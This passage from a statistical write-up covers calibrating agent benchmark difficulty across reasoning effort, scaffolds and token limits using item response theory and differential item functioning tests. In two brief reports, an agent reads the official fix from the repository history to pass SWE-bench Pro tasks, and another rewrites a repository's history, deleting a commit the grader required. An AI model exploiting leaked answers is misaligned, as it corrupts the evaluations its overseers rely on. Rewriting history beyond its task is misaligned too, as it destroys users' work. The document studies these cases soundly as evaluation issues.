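But ten runs per problem are enough to detect only very large changes. With 95% Wilson intervals, for example, a problem that a model passes once in ten runs at low effort must reach eight passes at high effort before the intervals separate. A problem that went from one pass to seven would be about 3 logits easier by the observed rates but would still count as unchanged. A large "unchanged" group in such a sorting is therefore poor evidence that the old difficulties hold.

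A more controlled experiment shows that the benefit of high reasoning effort can depend on how a problem is worded. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-5.4 lists of statements about who stands in front of whom, then asked a yes-or-no question about the two people at the ends of the line. With 4 to 1,024 names, accuracy rose from 77.1% without reasoning to 99.9% at high effort. With 2,048 names, it rose from 67.0% to 94.0% in the original wording, but fell from 67.5% to 65.0% when some statements were reworded to say who was behind whom, which left the answer unchanged.

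More reasoning effort can lower a model's average score. In *CaveBench* (2026), a set of image-based physics questions, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high effort, while a Gemini model fell from 15.5% to 8.0% on the same 200 questions. Sol's results also varied by scene, rising from 4 to 10 correct out of 10 on driven pendulums but falling from 7 to 5 on a scene about stress in transparent materials. The drop of two could easily be chance, and some of the pendulum gain may be too, because it is one of the more striking results among 20 scenes.

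### Effort in agents

Sun and colleagues ran eight models at several effort levels on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Pro, using one scaffold per benchmark. The models often solved more tasks at higher effort, but every model failed some Terminal-Bench tasks at its highest level that it had passed at its lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra-high effort, where it failed eight tasks it had previously passed and passed five it had previously failed.

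Sun and colleagues ran each task only once per effort level, so these results are not evidence that any task became harder. If effort made no difference and every task had an 84% chance of success, about 24 of the 89 results would differ between two runs. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which lowers the expected number, but chance could still easily produce 13 changes. In a further experiment on DeepSWE with four runs per task, they found that such reversals were about as common as chance would predict.

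More reasoning effort can raise an agent's average pass rate substantially and then stop helping. *GameASG-Bench* (2026) reports runs of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in Claude Code on 47 game-development tasks. The agent completed 7 tasks at low effort (about 38,000 reasoning tokens per task), 19 at high effort (about 138,000) and 18 at maximum effort (about 189,000). The increase from 7 to 19 is a gain of about 1.4 logits in the average pass rate. These totals don't show whether the tasks became easier by similar amounts.

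Agents' behavior provides better evidence for a task-specific effect. The original SWE-bench Pro containers include the repository's history, where an agent can sometimes find the official fix. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When they removed the history and restricted network access, Sol's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A calibration from low-effort runs would barely reflect this leak. At extra-high effort, only the tasks with a findable fix would become much easier than that calibration implies.

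Models also spend extra effort checking their work, which doesn't always help. On `sanitize-git-repo`, a task about cleaning a code repository, GLM-5.2 checked its work more at maximum effort but also rewrote the repository's history. That removed a commit the grader required, and the run failed, while its run at lower effort passed. These runs suggest how maximum effort could make the task harder, but one pair isn't enough to show that it does.

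Sun and colleagues also tried starting each task at the lowest effort and moving to the highest only after a correctness check failed. This matched or beat running everything at the highest effort for all models and benchmarks. Part of the advantage may come from the second attempt, so difficulties calibrated on single attempts can't be applied directly to these results.

### When effort meets a limit

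Higher reasoning effort makes runs longer, so an agent can hit a token or step limit that it stayed under at lower effort. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, the average run grew from 14.7 model calls at low effort to 28.4 at extra-high effort. A limit of 250 steps would hardly affect either, but a limit of 30 would cut off many of the runs at extra-high effort. Turning reasoning off can also lengthen runs. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls without reasoning and 5.4 at low effort, again on tasks it solved at every level.

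The token-limit model shows how this can reverse the benefit of effort. If higher effort raises the chance of success without a limit from 60% to 70% but doubles the tokens needed, then with a limit of 100,000 tokens the pass rate falls from 53% to 49% on the earlier short task and from 15% to 6% on the long one. The short task becomes 0.2 logits harder and the long one about 1.0 logit harder, whereas both would have become 0.44 logits easier without the limit.

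## Testing whether a task's difficulty has changed

Predictions about which tasks a new tool or token limit will affect can be wrong, so an evaluator should check them by running some tasks in both the old configuration X and the new configuration Y. In psychometrics, a task shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if test-takers of equal ability from two groups pass it at different rates. Here the two groups are the same models run in X and in Y. In the Rasch model, a task's DIF is the task-specific shift γ.

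1. Choose X and Y so that they differ only in the change of interest.
2. Run the same models in both, with a wide enough range of ability that most tasks have some passes and some failures.
3. Repeat the runs, alternating between X and Y so that a slow afternoon at the model provider affects both.
4. Fit a separate calibration to each configuration.
5. Use anchor tasks, which the change should not have affected, to put both calibrations on one scale.
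6. Compare each task's two difficulties, allowing for the number of tasks tested.
7. Rerun the tasks that stand out, because the largest of many noisy differences are usually overestimates.

Existing data rarely include the same models in both configurations. In *CurveShift*, Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether models released after September 2024 had improved more on hard tasks than on easy ones. In METR's data, newer models nearly always ran with newer scaffolds. On the longest tasks, only one newer model used a scaffold that also appeared in the earlier period, so the data could not show whether any gains on those tasks came from better models or better scaffolds.

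### Linking the two calibrations

An evaluator can't simply subtract the old difficulties from the new ones, because each calibration has its own arbitrary zero. Suppose a shorter time limit makes all ten tasks in an invented test one logit harder, and one of them a further 2 logits harder. If both calibrations set the average ability to 0, subtraction gives a change of 1 for nine tasks and 3 for the tenth. If both set the average difficulty to 0, it gives −0.2 and 1.8. Linking removes the discrepancy by subtracting the average change of the anchor tasks:

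$$\hat\gamma_j = (b_{jY} - b_{jX}) - \text{average of } (b_{kY} - b_{kX}) \text{ over the anchors } k$$

With any of the nine tasks as anchors, both versions now give a shift of 0 for the nine and 2 for the tenth. This also removes the uniform shift of one logit, which is correct because that shift doesn't harm the calibration.

The two-parameter model also has an arbitrary unit. One common method rescales the new difficulties to $Ab_{jY} + B$ and the new discriminations to $a_{jY}/A$. $A$ is the standard deviation of the anchors' difficulties in X divided by that in Y, and $B$ makes the anchors' average rescaled difficulty equal their average in X.

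### Choosing anchors when no task is known to be stable

The safest way to choose anchors is to use the records of old runs. If Y removes the browser, tasks that agents solved without opening it are good candidates. The evaluator can choose them before seeing any new results, so random variation in those results can't influence the choice.

Without such records, the evaluator has to assume that most tasks kept their relative difficulty. The evaluator can then link with the median change over all tasks, which a minority of changed tasks affects only slightly, or use *purification*, which starts with every task as an anchor, tests them all, drops those that appear to have changed, and repeats. Paquin and Jain (2026) included a purified second pass in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, a study of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Only 4,714 of the questions had shown negligible DIF in every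 comparison, so purification can leave far fewer anchors than expected.

If some anchor tasks have themselves changed in difficulty, unchanged tasks can appear to have changed. Suppose a bank has 50 tasks, 10 of which need a browser and become 1.5 logits harder without one. The evaluator picks 10 anchors, and 4 of them are browser tasks. The anchors' average change is then 0.6 logits, so every unaffected task appears 0.6 logits easier and the other browser tasks appear only 0.9 logits harder. With 63 runs of each task per configuration, and tasks that agents pass half the time, a test at the 5% level would wrongly flag about 39% of the unaffected tasks. With 251 runs it would flag 92%, because more data makes the test more sensitive to the false shift. Using the median change over all 50 tasks instead of the anchors' average would reduce the error to about 0.1 logits with 63 runs.

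Real results can depend heavily on the anchors. Meng and colleagues also studied 1,055 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, which involves no scaffold. They estimated how much better the newer models did on hard problems than expected from their ability. The gap was 0.72 logits when they estimated ability from easy problems, 0.32 from medium problems and 0.45 from both. An evaluator should therefore repeat the analysis with at least one other set of anchors.

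It's also risky to use the same data to choose anchors and to test whether other tasks' difficulty has changed. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) did this when comparing translated questions. Its anchors were the quarter of questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, and some of these may have looked stable by chance. Choosing anchors with half of the models' results and testing with the other half would avoid this problem.

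### Three tests for a single task

The *Mantel–Haenszel test*, which Holland and Thayer adapted for test items in 1988, compares pass rates among agents of similar ability. The evaluator sorts the runs into ability bands, for example by how many anchor tasks the agent passed, and counts four numbers in each band s. $A_s$ and $B_s$ are the passes and failures in X, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are those in Y, and $N_s$ is their total. The combined odds ratio is

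$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_s A_sD_s/N_s}{\sum_s B_sC_s/N_s}$$

If the task hasn't changed, the ratio should be close to 1. In the Rasch model, its logarithm estimates γ. Take an invented task with two ability bands:

| Ability band | X: passes, failures | Y: passes, failures |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | 12, 28 | 6, 34 |
| Higher | 30, 10 | 22, 18 |

The odds ratio is (5.10 + 6.75)/(2.10 + 2.75) = 2.44, so the task is about 0.89 logits harder in Y. The usual significance test compares the 42 passes in X with the 35 expected if the task hadn't changed, and gives a p-value of about 0.02.

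This test can miss a change in discrimination. If a task becomes easier for weak agents and harder for strong ones, the effects can cancel. *Logistic regression* can detect both kinds of change:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\hat\theta + \beta_2G + \beta_3\hat\theta G$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the agent's estimated ability on the linked scale, and G is 0 in X and 1 in Y. $\beta_2$ measures uniform DIF, a change in the log-odds that is equal at every ability. If $\beta_3$ is zero, the task's difficulty has risen by $-\beta_2/\beta_1$. $\beta_3$ measures non-uniform DIF, a change in discrimination. For example, if $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_3 = -0.5$, the discrimination is half as large in Y as in X. The evaluator tests $\beta_3$ first, because $\beta_2$ alone doesn't describe the change if the curves have different slopes.

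The *likelihood-ratio test* fits one IRT model to both configurations at once, so it needs no separate linking step. In the first fit, the anchors and the tested task have the same parameters in X and Y, while the agents' abilities may differ. In the second fit, the tested task gets its own difficulty in Y. If $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$ are the log-likelihoods of the two fits, the test statistic is

$$G^2 = 2(\ell_1 - \ell_0)$$

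In large samples, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. If the task also gets its own discrimination in Y, the threshold is 5.99. This test accounts for the uncertainty in the abilities, but it requires a new fit for every task and enough models to estimate the parameters well.

Changes in discrimination are hard to test. Dhar and colleagues tested only difficulty, because discriminations varied so much between languages that they couldn't find stable anchors for them. When Meng and colleagues let both the discrimination of hard problems and the newer models' advantage on them vary, the estimated advantage sometimes changed sign depending on where the fitting algorithm started. They instead fixed the ratio of the hard problems' discrimination to that of the rest, and tried several values. The advantage was 0.40 logits at a ratio of 1 and 0.74 logits at a ratio of 0.83, after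 a small correction for bias. An evaluator with few models should do the same, because a single estimate of γ wouldn't show this uncertainty.

### How many runs a test needs

With n runs per configuration and a known ability, the variance of the estimated change in log-odds is about 2/(np(1−p)), where p is the chance of success. To detect a change of δ logits, an evaluator therefore needs about

$$n = \frac{2(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2}{p(1-p)\delta^2}$$

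runs in each configuration. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the change, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84.

An evaluator who tests 50 unchanged tasks at the 5% level should expect 2.5 false alarms. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, is to test each task at the 0.1% level, which raises $z_\alpha$ to 3.29. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Dhar and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged tasks.

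Ndzomga found a median cost of $3.26 per task run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's version of SWE-bench Verified. These are the costs of testing 50 tasks in two configurations at that price:

| Change to detect | Chance of success | Significance level | Runs per task and configuration | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 logit | 50% | 5% | 63 | $20,500 |
| 0.5 logits | 50% | 5% | 251 | $81,800 |
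| 1 logit | 50% | 0.1% | 137 | $44,700 |
| 1 logit | 90% | 5% | 174 | $56,700 |

The formula assumes that p(1−p) stays about the same. If a task's pass rate falls from 50% to 27%, a change of one logit, the first row should be 71 runs instead of 63. The price per run affects the total cost much more. Ndzomga's costs ranged from $0.08 to $32 per task run, which would put the total in the first row anywhere from about $500 to $200,000.

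### Estimating the spread of the shifts instead

An evaluator who wants to know whether the calibration as a whole is still usable only needs to estimate how much the shifts vary across tasks, without deciding whether each task has shifted. The usual way is to treat the shifts as a *random effect*, meaning that each $\gamma_j$ is a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. Hardy and colleagues estimated their task-by-scaffold variance this way.

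If $v_j$ is the sampling variance of task j's estimated shift, then

$$\hat\tau^2 = \text{variance of the } \hat\gamma_j - \text{average } v_j$$

Suppose an evaluator runs 50 tasks 10 times each per configuration, every task has a 50% chance of success, and the true τ is 1 logit. Each estimated shift has a sampling variance of 0.8, which is far too large to judge single tasks. But the variance across the 50 estimates would be about 1.8, compared with 0.8 ± 0.16 if no task had changed, so the evaluator would clearly detect the spread and could place τ between roughly 0.5 and 1.3 logits. At $3.26 per run, this would cost $3,260, about a sixth of the cost of the cheapest design in the table. In practice it's better to fit a logistic model with random effects to the individual runs, because the estimated log-odds are infinite for any task that the agent passes in every run or fails in every run.

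The value of τ shows how much error to expect from using the old difficulties. If τ = 1 and the shifts are independent, the expected error is about 0.22 logits on a 20-task test. The model also prevents overcorrection on single tasks. If a task in this example appears 2 logits harder, the best estimate is that it is 2 × 1/(1 + 0.8) = 1.1 logits harder, because much of such a large difference is probably chance.

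Even when τ is small, a few tasks may have become much harder. If a tenth of the tasks become 1.5 logits harder and the rest don't change, the standard deviation is only 0.45 logits. Small changes to every task could produce the same value. If the evaluator suspects a particular group beforehand, testing the group as a whole takes far fewer runs than testing its tasks one by one. With 5 browser tasks and 45 others, 10 runs per configuration give a standard error of 0.42 logits for the difference between the groups, so a shift of 1.5 logits would be easy to detect.

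### Why repeated runs can't replace different models

Running one model 63 times in each configuration measures precisely how the change affects that model, but not whether the task became harder for other models. An evaluator who tested just one model on `bn-fit-modify`, the statistics task in Anthropic's memory experiment, could conclude that the memory limit makes the task impossible or that it makes no difference, depending on the model's usual approach.

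Let ω be the standard deviation of this three-way effect between task, model and configuration. With M models and R runs of each per configuration, the variance of a task's estimated shift is about

$$\frac{2\omega^2}{M} + \frac{2}{MRp(1-p)}$$

Running each model more times reduces only the second term. With ω = 0.5 logits and p = 0.5, running one model 63 times gives a standard error of 0.79 logits, and no number of further runs could bring it below 0.71. Running 63 models once each gives a standard error of 0.37. Running 21 models three times each is a good compromise, because it gives 0.39 and also lets the evaluator separate the three-way effect from chance.

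Models that share a developer or a base model provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Paquin and Jain's 1,000 models include only 869 distinct checkpoints and 50 combinations of model family and size. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, excluded near-duplicates by requiring the correlation between any two models' patterns of right and wrong answers to be below 0.8. In the LiveCodeBench study, the 95% interval for the newer models' advantage was 0.09 to 0.60 logits when Meng and colleagues resampled the 66 models, but −0.25 to 0.73 when they resampled the 11 model families. The second interval includes zero, so their result doesn't reliably extend to a new family.

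### DIF tests on language models so far

In the experiment closest to a comparison of configurations, Dhar and colleagues ran about 100 models on the same questions in several languages. On MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, an average of 48.3% of the tested problems differed significantly in difficulty from the English version after linking. The average size of the shift across all tested problems was 1.14 logits. Chance can't explain shifts this large, because with one answer from each of 102 models, it would produce an average apparent shift of only about 0.2 logits on a problem that half the models solve. On Global MMLU, a set of general knowledge questions, 31.8% had changed in difficulty.

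Model rankings stayed fairly stable under these changes. When Dhar and colleagues used one language's difficulties to choose half of the questions, models' scores on that half had a rank correlation of 0.949 with their full MGSM scores in another language. This is weak evidence about the difficulties, though, because a random half of the questions preserved the ranking within a language about equally well.

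Paquin and Jain applied the Mantel–Haenszel test to model families on MMLU, with 319 Llama models as the reference group. They found moderate or large DIF on 42.9% of questions for Mixtral models, 44.9% for Solar and 30.2% for Yi. In the usual classification, moderate DIF starts at about 0.43 logits. The study compared different models under similar conditions, so its results are evidence of task-by-model effects, not configuration effects.

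A DIF test can also mislead if one ability doesn't describe the models well. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on 398 prompts from HarmBench, which tests whether models refuse harmful requests. Testing each prompt at the 5% level flagged 94 prompts, when about 20 would be expected by chance. With a stricter cutoff, taken from 5,000 simulated data sets without DIF, 13 remained. Only one remained when the researchers matched models separately on direct requests, requests within a longer context and requests for copyrighted text.

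Much of the apparent DIF may therefore have come from combining three kinds of refusal into one score. But matching on separate abilities can also hide real differences, as Stewart and colleagues acknowledge, because the abilities are estimated from the same prompts that are being tested for DIF. If agents were matched on a separate "browser ability", a shift shared by all browser tasks would be counted as lower ability, and the tasks would pass the test. That would be fine for an evaluator who reports browser ability separately, but misleading for one who wants to keep using a single scale.

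A limited literature search in late 2026 found no published test for differential item functioning (DIF) between agent scaffolds. In the nearest result, Ge and colleagues estimated model abilities on Terminal-Bench 2.0 twice, once from runs with the Terminus 2 scaffold and once from runs with all scaffolds. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.974. This doesn't show that task difficulties hold across scaffolds, because the second set of runs includes the first and stable abilities don't guarantee stable difficulties.

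The runs that Shi and colleagues released could provide a first answer. Each task has nine runs per scaffold across three GPT models, which is too few to test individual tasks but enough to estimate τ precisely for those models. Three models from one developer are too few to show whether the same shifts would occur in other models.

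## Models that give scaffold and budget their own terms

An evaluator can include the configuration in the model instead of recalibrating for each one. Michigan Tech's *Item Response Theory* describes an IRT model as a kind of logistic regression. The model has one term for the test-taker and one for the item, and the evaluator can add another for the scaffold or token budget.

| Added term | Log-odds of success | Assumption | Data needed |
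|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold | $\theta_m + \theta_s - b_j$ | A scaffold helps every model equally on every task | Scaffolds that share models |
| Condition | $\theta_m - \delta_c - b_j$ | The conditions as a whole shift every task equally | The same models under several conditions |
| Budget | $\theta_m + \kappa\ln(T/T_0) - b_j$ | Each doubling of the token limit T is worth the same number of logits | The same models at three or more limits |
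| Task-specific shift | $\theta_{mc} - b_j - \gamma_{jc}$ | Shifts are independent draws from a normal distribution | The same tasks and several shared models in each configuration |
| Several abilities | $\sum_d a_{jd}\theta_{mcd} - b_j$ | A few abilities explain all the shifts | Many tasks for each ability |
| Distance | $\theta_{mc} - b_j - \lVert z_{mc} - w_j\rVert$ | Agents and tasks have positions on a map, and agents do better on nearby tasks | Many agents on every task |

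Models with a scaffold, condition or budget term still give each task a single difficulty. They can account for a change that makes every task harder or easier by the same amount, but if a new scaffold makes only browser tasks harder, they will be wrong about those tasks.

### Adding the abilities of model and scaffold

Ge and colleagues wanted to combine leaderboards that rarely test the same agents but often share models or scaffolds. They fitted the sum of model and scaffold ability described earlier to public results from four coding benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and GSO, which asks agents to make programs run faster. They then predicted the results of agents left out of the fit. The model and scaffold of each held-out agent had to appear separately in the remaining data. They could run this test only on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0, because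 the other two benchmarks ran every model with one fixed scaffold.

Their measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1.

| Prediction from | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The task's average pass rate, ignoring the agent | 0.852 | 0.839 |
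| Model ability plus scaffold ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| An "oracle", the standard model fitted to all results, including the held-out ones | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum closes 80% of the gap between the top and bottom rows on SWE-bench Verified and 88% on Terminal-Bench. So the abilities of a known model and a known scaffold predict fairly well how a new pairing of them will do. This applies only to the more popular scaffolds, though. In the combined data from all four benchmarks, 46 of the 72 scaffolds appear in only one agent, so they can't be in both the held-out and the remaining data.

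Ge and colleagues also compared eight formulas for combining the two abilities, using held-out results from SWE-bench Verified. The sum, a weighted sum and a sum that lets models differ in their sensitivity to scaffolds all had an AUC of 0.939. A formula based on squares had 0.938, the larger ability alone and the smaller ability alone each had 0.937, and the product had 0.933. Only the harmonic mean was clearly worse, at 0.815. Formulas with similar scores can have very different implications. For example, if only the larger ability counted, a scaffold weaker than its model would make no difference. The sum's advantage of 0.002 over that formula is little reason to prefer it. Scaffolds that occur only once don't help to choose between the formulas, because almost any formula can fit a scaffold's only agent by adjusting the scaffold's ability.

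Each of the eight formulas produces an ability, and the model then subtracts the same task difficulty $b_j$ from it whatever the scaffold. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether a task's difficulty changes with the scaffold. The oracle doesn't test this either, because it also has one difficulty per task.

AUC also detects such changes poorly. If every prediction were one logit too high, the AUC would stay the same. As a rough example, take an agent that passes half the tasks in a bank whose difficulties have a standard deviation of 2.4 logits. If a tenth of the tasks become 1.5 logits harder, predicting from the old difficulties instead of the new ones lowers the AUC by less than 0.01. In the earlier browser example, a change of this size caused an error of 0.52 logits in a short test. Shifts on every task as large as those Hardy and colleagues estimated would lower the AUC by about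 0.04, but the gap to the oracle wouldn't reveal this loss because it would affect the oracle's predictions too.

The correlation of 0.974 between model abilities estimated from Terminus 2 runs and those estimated from all runs is also weak evidence that ability is a sum of two parts. Models on Terminal-Bench ran with only 2.98 scaffolds on average, and Ge and colleagues suggest that the correlation may be so high because splitting ability into two parts hardly restricts the fit when each model has so few scaffolds.

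They also caution that the two abilities may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialized scaffolds. A scaffold's effect could then differ from model to model, so a single scaffold ability would not be enough and each agent would need its own ability.

### One term for all the conditions

A single condition term covers everything about a configuration. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* appears to use one, c, in the model σ(θ − z + c), which it reports fitting to 5,785 results from 7 subjects, 89 tasks and 10 conditions. The AUC was 0.900 on the 80% of results used for fitting and 0.883 on the rest.

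The lab doesn't define z and c or name the ten conditions, though it would be natural to read z as the task's difficulty and c as the effect of a scaffold or budget. The results are part of Stanford AIMS Lab's *measurement db*, a collection from 270 benchmarks, in which "condition" can mean something other than a scaffold or budget. In the lab's *MMLU* data, for example, the condition field holds the question's subject area. The *Models* documentation for torch_measure, the lab's analysis software, distinguishes "condition-aware" from "trial-aware" models, which suggests that a condition isn't just a repeated attempt.

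The number of results equals exactly 65 full passes through the 89 tasks, which could mean 65 of the 70 possible pairs of subject and condition run once each, or 13 pairs run five times each. With only 13 pairs, few subjects would share conditions, and the data could barely separate c from θ. Either way, the lab split the data by individual result, so the held-out results probably come from conditions also used in the fit. The AUC of 0.883 on those results is weak evidence of how well the model would predict results under a new condition.

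If c does describe test conditions, this is a many-facet Rasch model, which torch_measure also offers. Psychologists use such models when several raters mark the same essays and some raters are stricter than others. *Package {rasch}*, the manual of an add-on for the statistics language R, has a separate model for cases where the scale's unit also varies. For agents, this would be

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\rho_c(\theta_m - \delta_c - b_j))$$

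where $\rho_c$ makes every success curve in configuration c steeper or flatter. An unreliable model service that adds randomness to all tasks might lower it. Estimating $\rho_c$ requires models with a wide range of abilities, because a flatter curve shows up as a smaller difference between strong and weak ones.

### Treating the budget as a number

Patel and colleagues gave each model a separate ability at each level of reasoning effort. This requires no assumption about how effort affects performance, but it can't predict results at untested levels. A budget term allows predictions for token limits between or beyond those tested. If κ is 0.3, any tenfold increase in the limit adds 0.69 logits on every task.

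Extrapolating beyond the tested token limits is risky. The long task in the earlier token-limit example had a pass rate of 15% at 100,000 tokens and 45% at 400,000. A budget term fitted to those two points predicts 84% at 2 million tokens, while the token-limit curve levels off and gives 59%. An evaluator needs at least a third limit to detect that the gains are shrinking. Long tasks also gain more from extra tokens than short ones, so a single $\kappa$ is wrong for both. Giving each task its own $\kappa_j$ fixes this, but requires running every task at several limits.

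The budget term should use the token limit the evaluator sets, not the number of tokens the agent uses. Agents may use many tokens on a task because they are failing it, so a model that used that count could wrongly estimate that extra tokens make success less likely.

### Random shifts and shifts with a known cause

Estimating a separate difficulty for every task in every configuration amounts to a new calibration. Treating $\gamma_{jc}$ as a random effect is a compromise, because it keeps tasks with few new runs close to their old difficulties. This differs from a common arrangement in educational testing, described in *The Mixed-Coefficients Multinomial Logit Model*, where only ability is random and the item parameters are fixed.

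For a configuration with no runs, the best guess for every shift is zero, but the model still gives a measure of how uncertain that guess is. Hardy and colleagues estimated a spread of 1.03 logits. An agent two logits above a task's old difficulty would have an 88% chance of passing if nothing had changed. Averaged over possible shifts with that spread, the chance is about 85%.

The usual random effect treats the shifts as independent, which is wrong when many tasks depend on the same tool. *Explanatory* IRT models handle this by using known properties of the tasks and configurations:

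$$\gamma_{jc} = \sum_k\sum_l \lambda_{kl}\,x_{jk}\,q_{cl} + \varepsilon_{jc}$$

Here $x_{jk}$ is a property of the task, such as needing online documentation; $q_{cl}$ is a property of the configuration, such as having no browser; and $\lambda_{kl}$ is the shift when both are present. The last term, $\varepsilon_{jc}$, is whatever the listed properties don't explain. If 50 tasks need a browser, the evaluator can estimate one $\lambda$ from runs on ten of them and apply it to the other 40. With enough earlier configurations, the model can predict shifts for a configuration that hasn't been run yet. The labels must be correct, though, and cover the properties that matter.

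A task's features can predict its general difficulty reasonably well. Ge and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 rate tasks on 15 features, such as how much specialist knowledge a task requires and how hard its solution is to check. They combined the ratings with an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model computes from the task's text and solution. On SWE-bench Verified tasks left out of the fit, predictions from the ratings and embedding had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.718 from the agent's average success rate alone and 0.945 for the oracle. On benchmarks left out entirely, the ratings alone reached 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, compared with about 0.91 for the oracles.

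The features describe only tasks, so the model predicts one difficulty per task and can't predict how a particular task's difficulty shifts between configurations. It identifies scaffolds only by name. As Ge and colleagues point out, a scaffold's ability is mathematically the weight on a yes-or-no feature for that scaffold, so the weight gives no information about a new scaffold. They didn't use richer features because scaffolds lack standardized descriptions. A configuration record with fixed fields for tools, memory and limits would provide a standardized description.

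A similar approach can explain the agent's contribution to success. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran three models with two scaffolds in eight scientific domains. They first used separate questions to estimate each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain. A second statistical model then predicted success on the agent tasks from these abilities, the domain, the scope of the problem, the scaffold and the level of verbosity. Because the ability estimates didn't use the agent runs, they couldn't include the effect of the scaffold. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the combination of domain and scope for 30.1%, the scaffold for 1.5% and verbosity for 0.1%.

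Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the scaffold matters very little. That is too broad a conclusion to draw from two fairly basic scaffolds and three models as different as GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. There could also still be large shifts on particular tasks even if the average effect is small.

### Several abilities, or positions on a map

A model can give each agent several abilities and let the configuration change them separately while the task parameters stay fixed. Suppose removing the browser lowers an agent's web ability by 1.5 logits and leaves its coding ability alone. For that agent, a task with a weight of 1 on web ability becomes 1.5 logits harder, one with a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.75 logits harder, and a pure coding task doesn't change. The old calibration can therefore still hold after a change that would invalidate a model with only one ability, but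 only if the calibration already includes the right abilities. If every agent in it had the same browser, the web and coding weights may be impossible to tell apart.

The latent space item response model (LSIRM) gives each test-taker and each item a position on a map and subtracts the distance between them from the log-odds of success, so nobody has to name the abilities involved. In an invented example with positions on a line, task A is at 0 and task B is at 3. Switching an agent from scaffold X to scaffold Y moves it from 1 to 2, which makes task A one logit harder for it and task B one logit easier. If the switch moves every model in the same way, the tasks' relative difficulty changes for all of them, but if it moves models in different directions, no single set of corrected difficulties can fit.

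Luo and colleagues mapped 1,348 language models and 5,761 ordinary questions in two dimensions. Such a map doesn't show why questions cluster. The 250 navigation questions formed two groups, and the correct answer was "No" for all 145 questions in one and "Yes" for all 105 in the other. The researchers then added a term for how well each model does on questions with a given correct answer. Leaving this term out of the score moved two models hundreds of places in opposite directions in the ranking, although their totals differed by only 14 questions.

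Agent evaluators could add the same kind of term for groups such as browser tasks, and use the map to look for shifts with no known cause. Luo and colleagues make each model's terms sum to zero over the groups so that they don't duplicate its general ability. However, there is much less data on agents. A two-dimensional map needs a difficulty and two coordinates for each task, and a benchmark with 20 agents has only 20 passes or failures per task to estimate them from. Maps from separate fits also can't be compared directly, because rotating or reflecting a map doesn't change its distances.

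### Changing a task's parameters after seeing the run

Duan and colleagues adjust difficulty and discrimination for each pairing of agent and task, based on what the agent did. A language model summarizes the log of the run under four headings: the goal, the code the agent explored, its edits and its overall path. A small neural network turns the summary into two limited corrections:

$$a_{ij} = a_j + \Delta a_{ij}, \qquad b_{ij} = b_j + \Delta b_{ij}$$

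Here i is the agent. Each task's floor for lucky guesses and ceiling on success stay fixed, so the corrections can't represent a new harness that makes a task impossible.

The corrections can't be known before the agent runs, since there is no log to summarize, so Duan and colleagues use the shared $a_j$ and $b_j$ for a new agent. They use the summaries only to choose the test tasks and train the system that estimates ability, and the summaries do seem to help with that. With a test of 10% of the tasks, the average error in the predicted full score over four software benchmarks was 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose to 0.054 when the tasks were chosen without summaries, and to 0.068 when the estimator was trained without them. On SWE-bench Verified, however, leaving them out of the training made practically no difference (0.042 instead of 0.043).

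These gains come from better shared parameters, so they aren't evidence that the method can correct for a new scaffold. Each correction mixes the effects of the model, the scaffold and that particular run. It might also partly reflect whether the run succeeded, because the summarizing model sees both the official fix and the agent's patch. But Duan and colleagues told the summarizing model not to judge correctness, and summaries of a success and a failure on the same task were only slightly further apart than summaries of runs with the same outcome. Averaging $\Delta b_{ij}$ over many models with one scaffold might give a rough estimate of γ, but only after those models have run with that scaffold.

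### What the data can't separate

If every scaffold in a data set ran with only one model, and every model with only one scaffold, the data can't separate a model's ability from its scaffold's. Raising one by a logit and lowering the other by a logit changes no prediction, so the data determine only the ability of the whole agent. A condition term has the same problem, and so does a budget term if no model ran with more than one limit. Similarly, an agent may fail browser tasks more often than its ability suggests because the scaffold has a poor browser or because the model is bad at reading web pages, and repeating the runs won't separate these causes. The data can still be used to estimate an overall ability for each agent and one average difficulty for each task.

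Statistical software may still report separate abilities for the language model and the scaffold. Suppose an agent's total ability is 2 logits above average, and the priors have standard deviations of 2 logits for language models and 1 logit for scaffolds. The software will attribute 1.6 logits to the language model and 0.4 to the scaffold, purely because of those priors. Ge and colleagues report that scaffolds seen only once, with a capable language model, tend to have high estimated abilities. This kind of split could produce that pattern.

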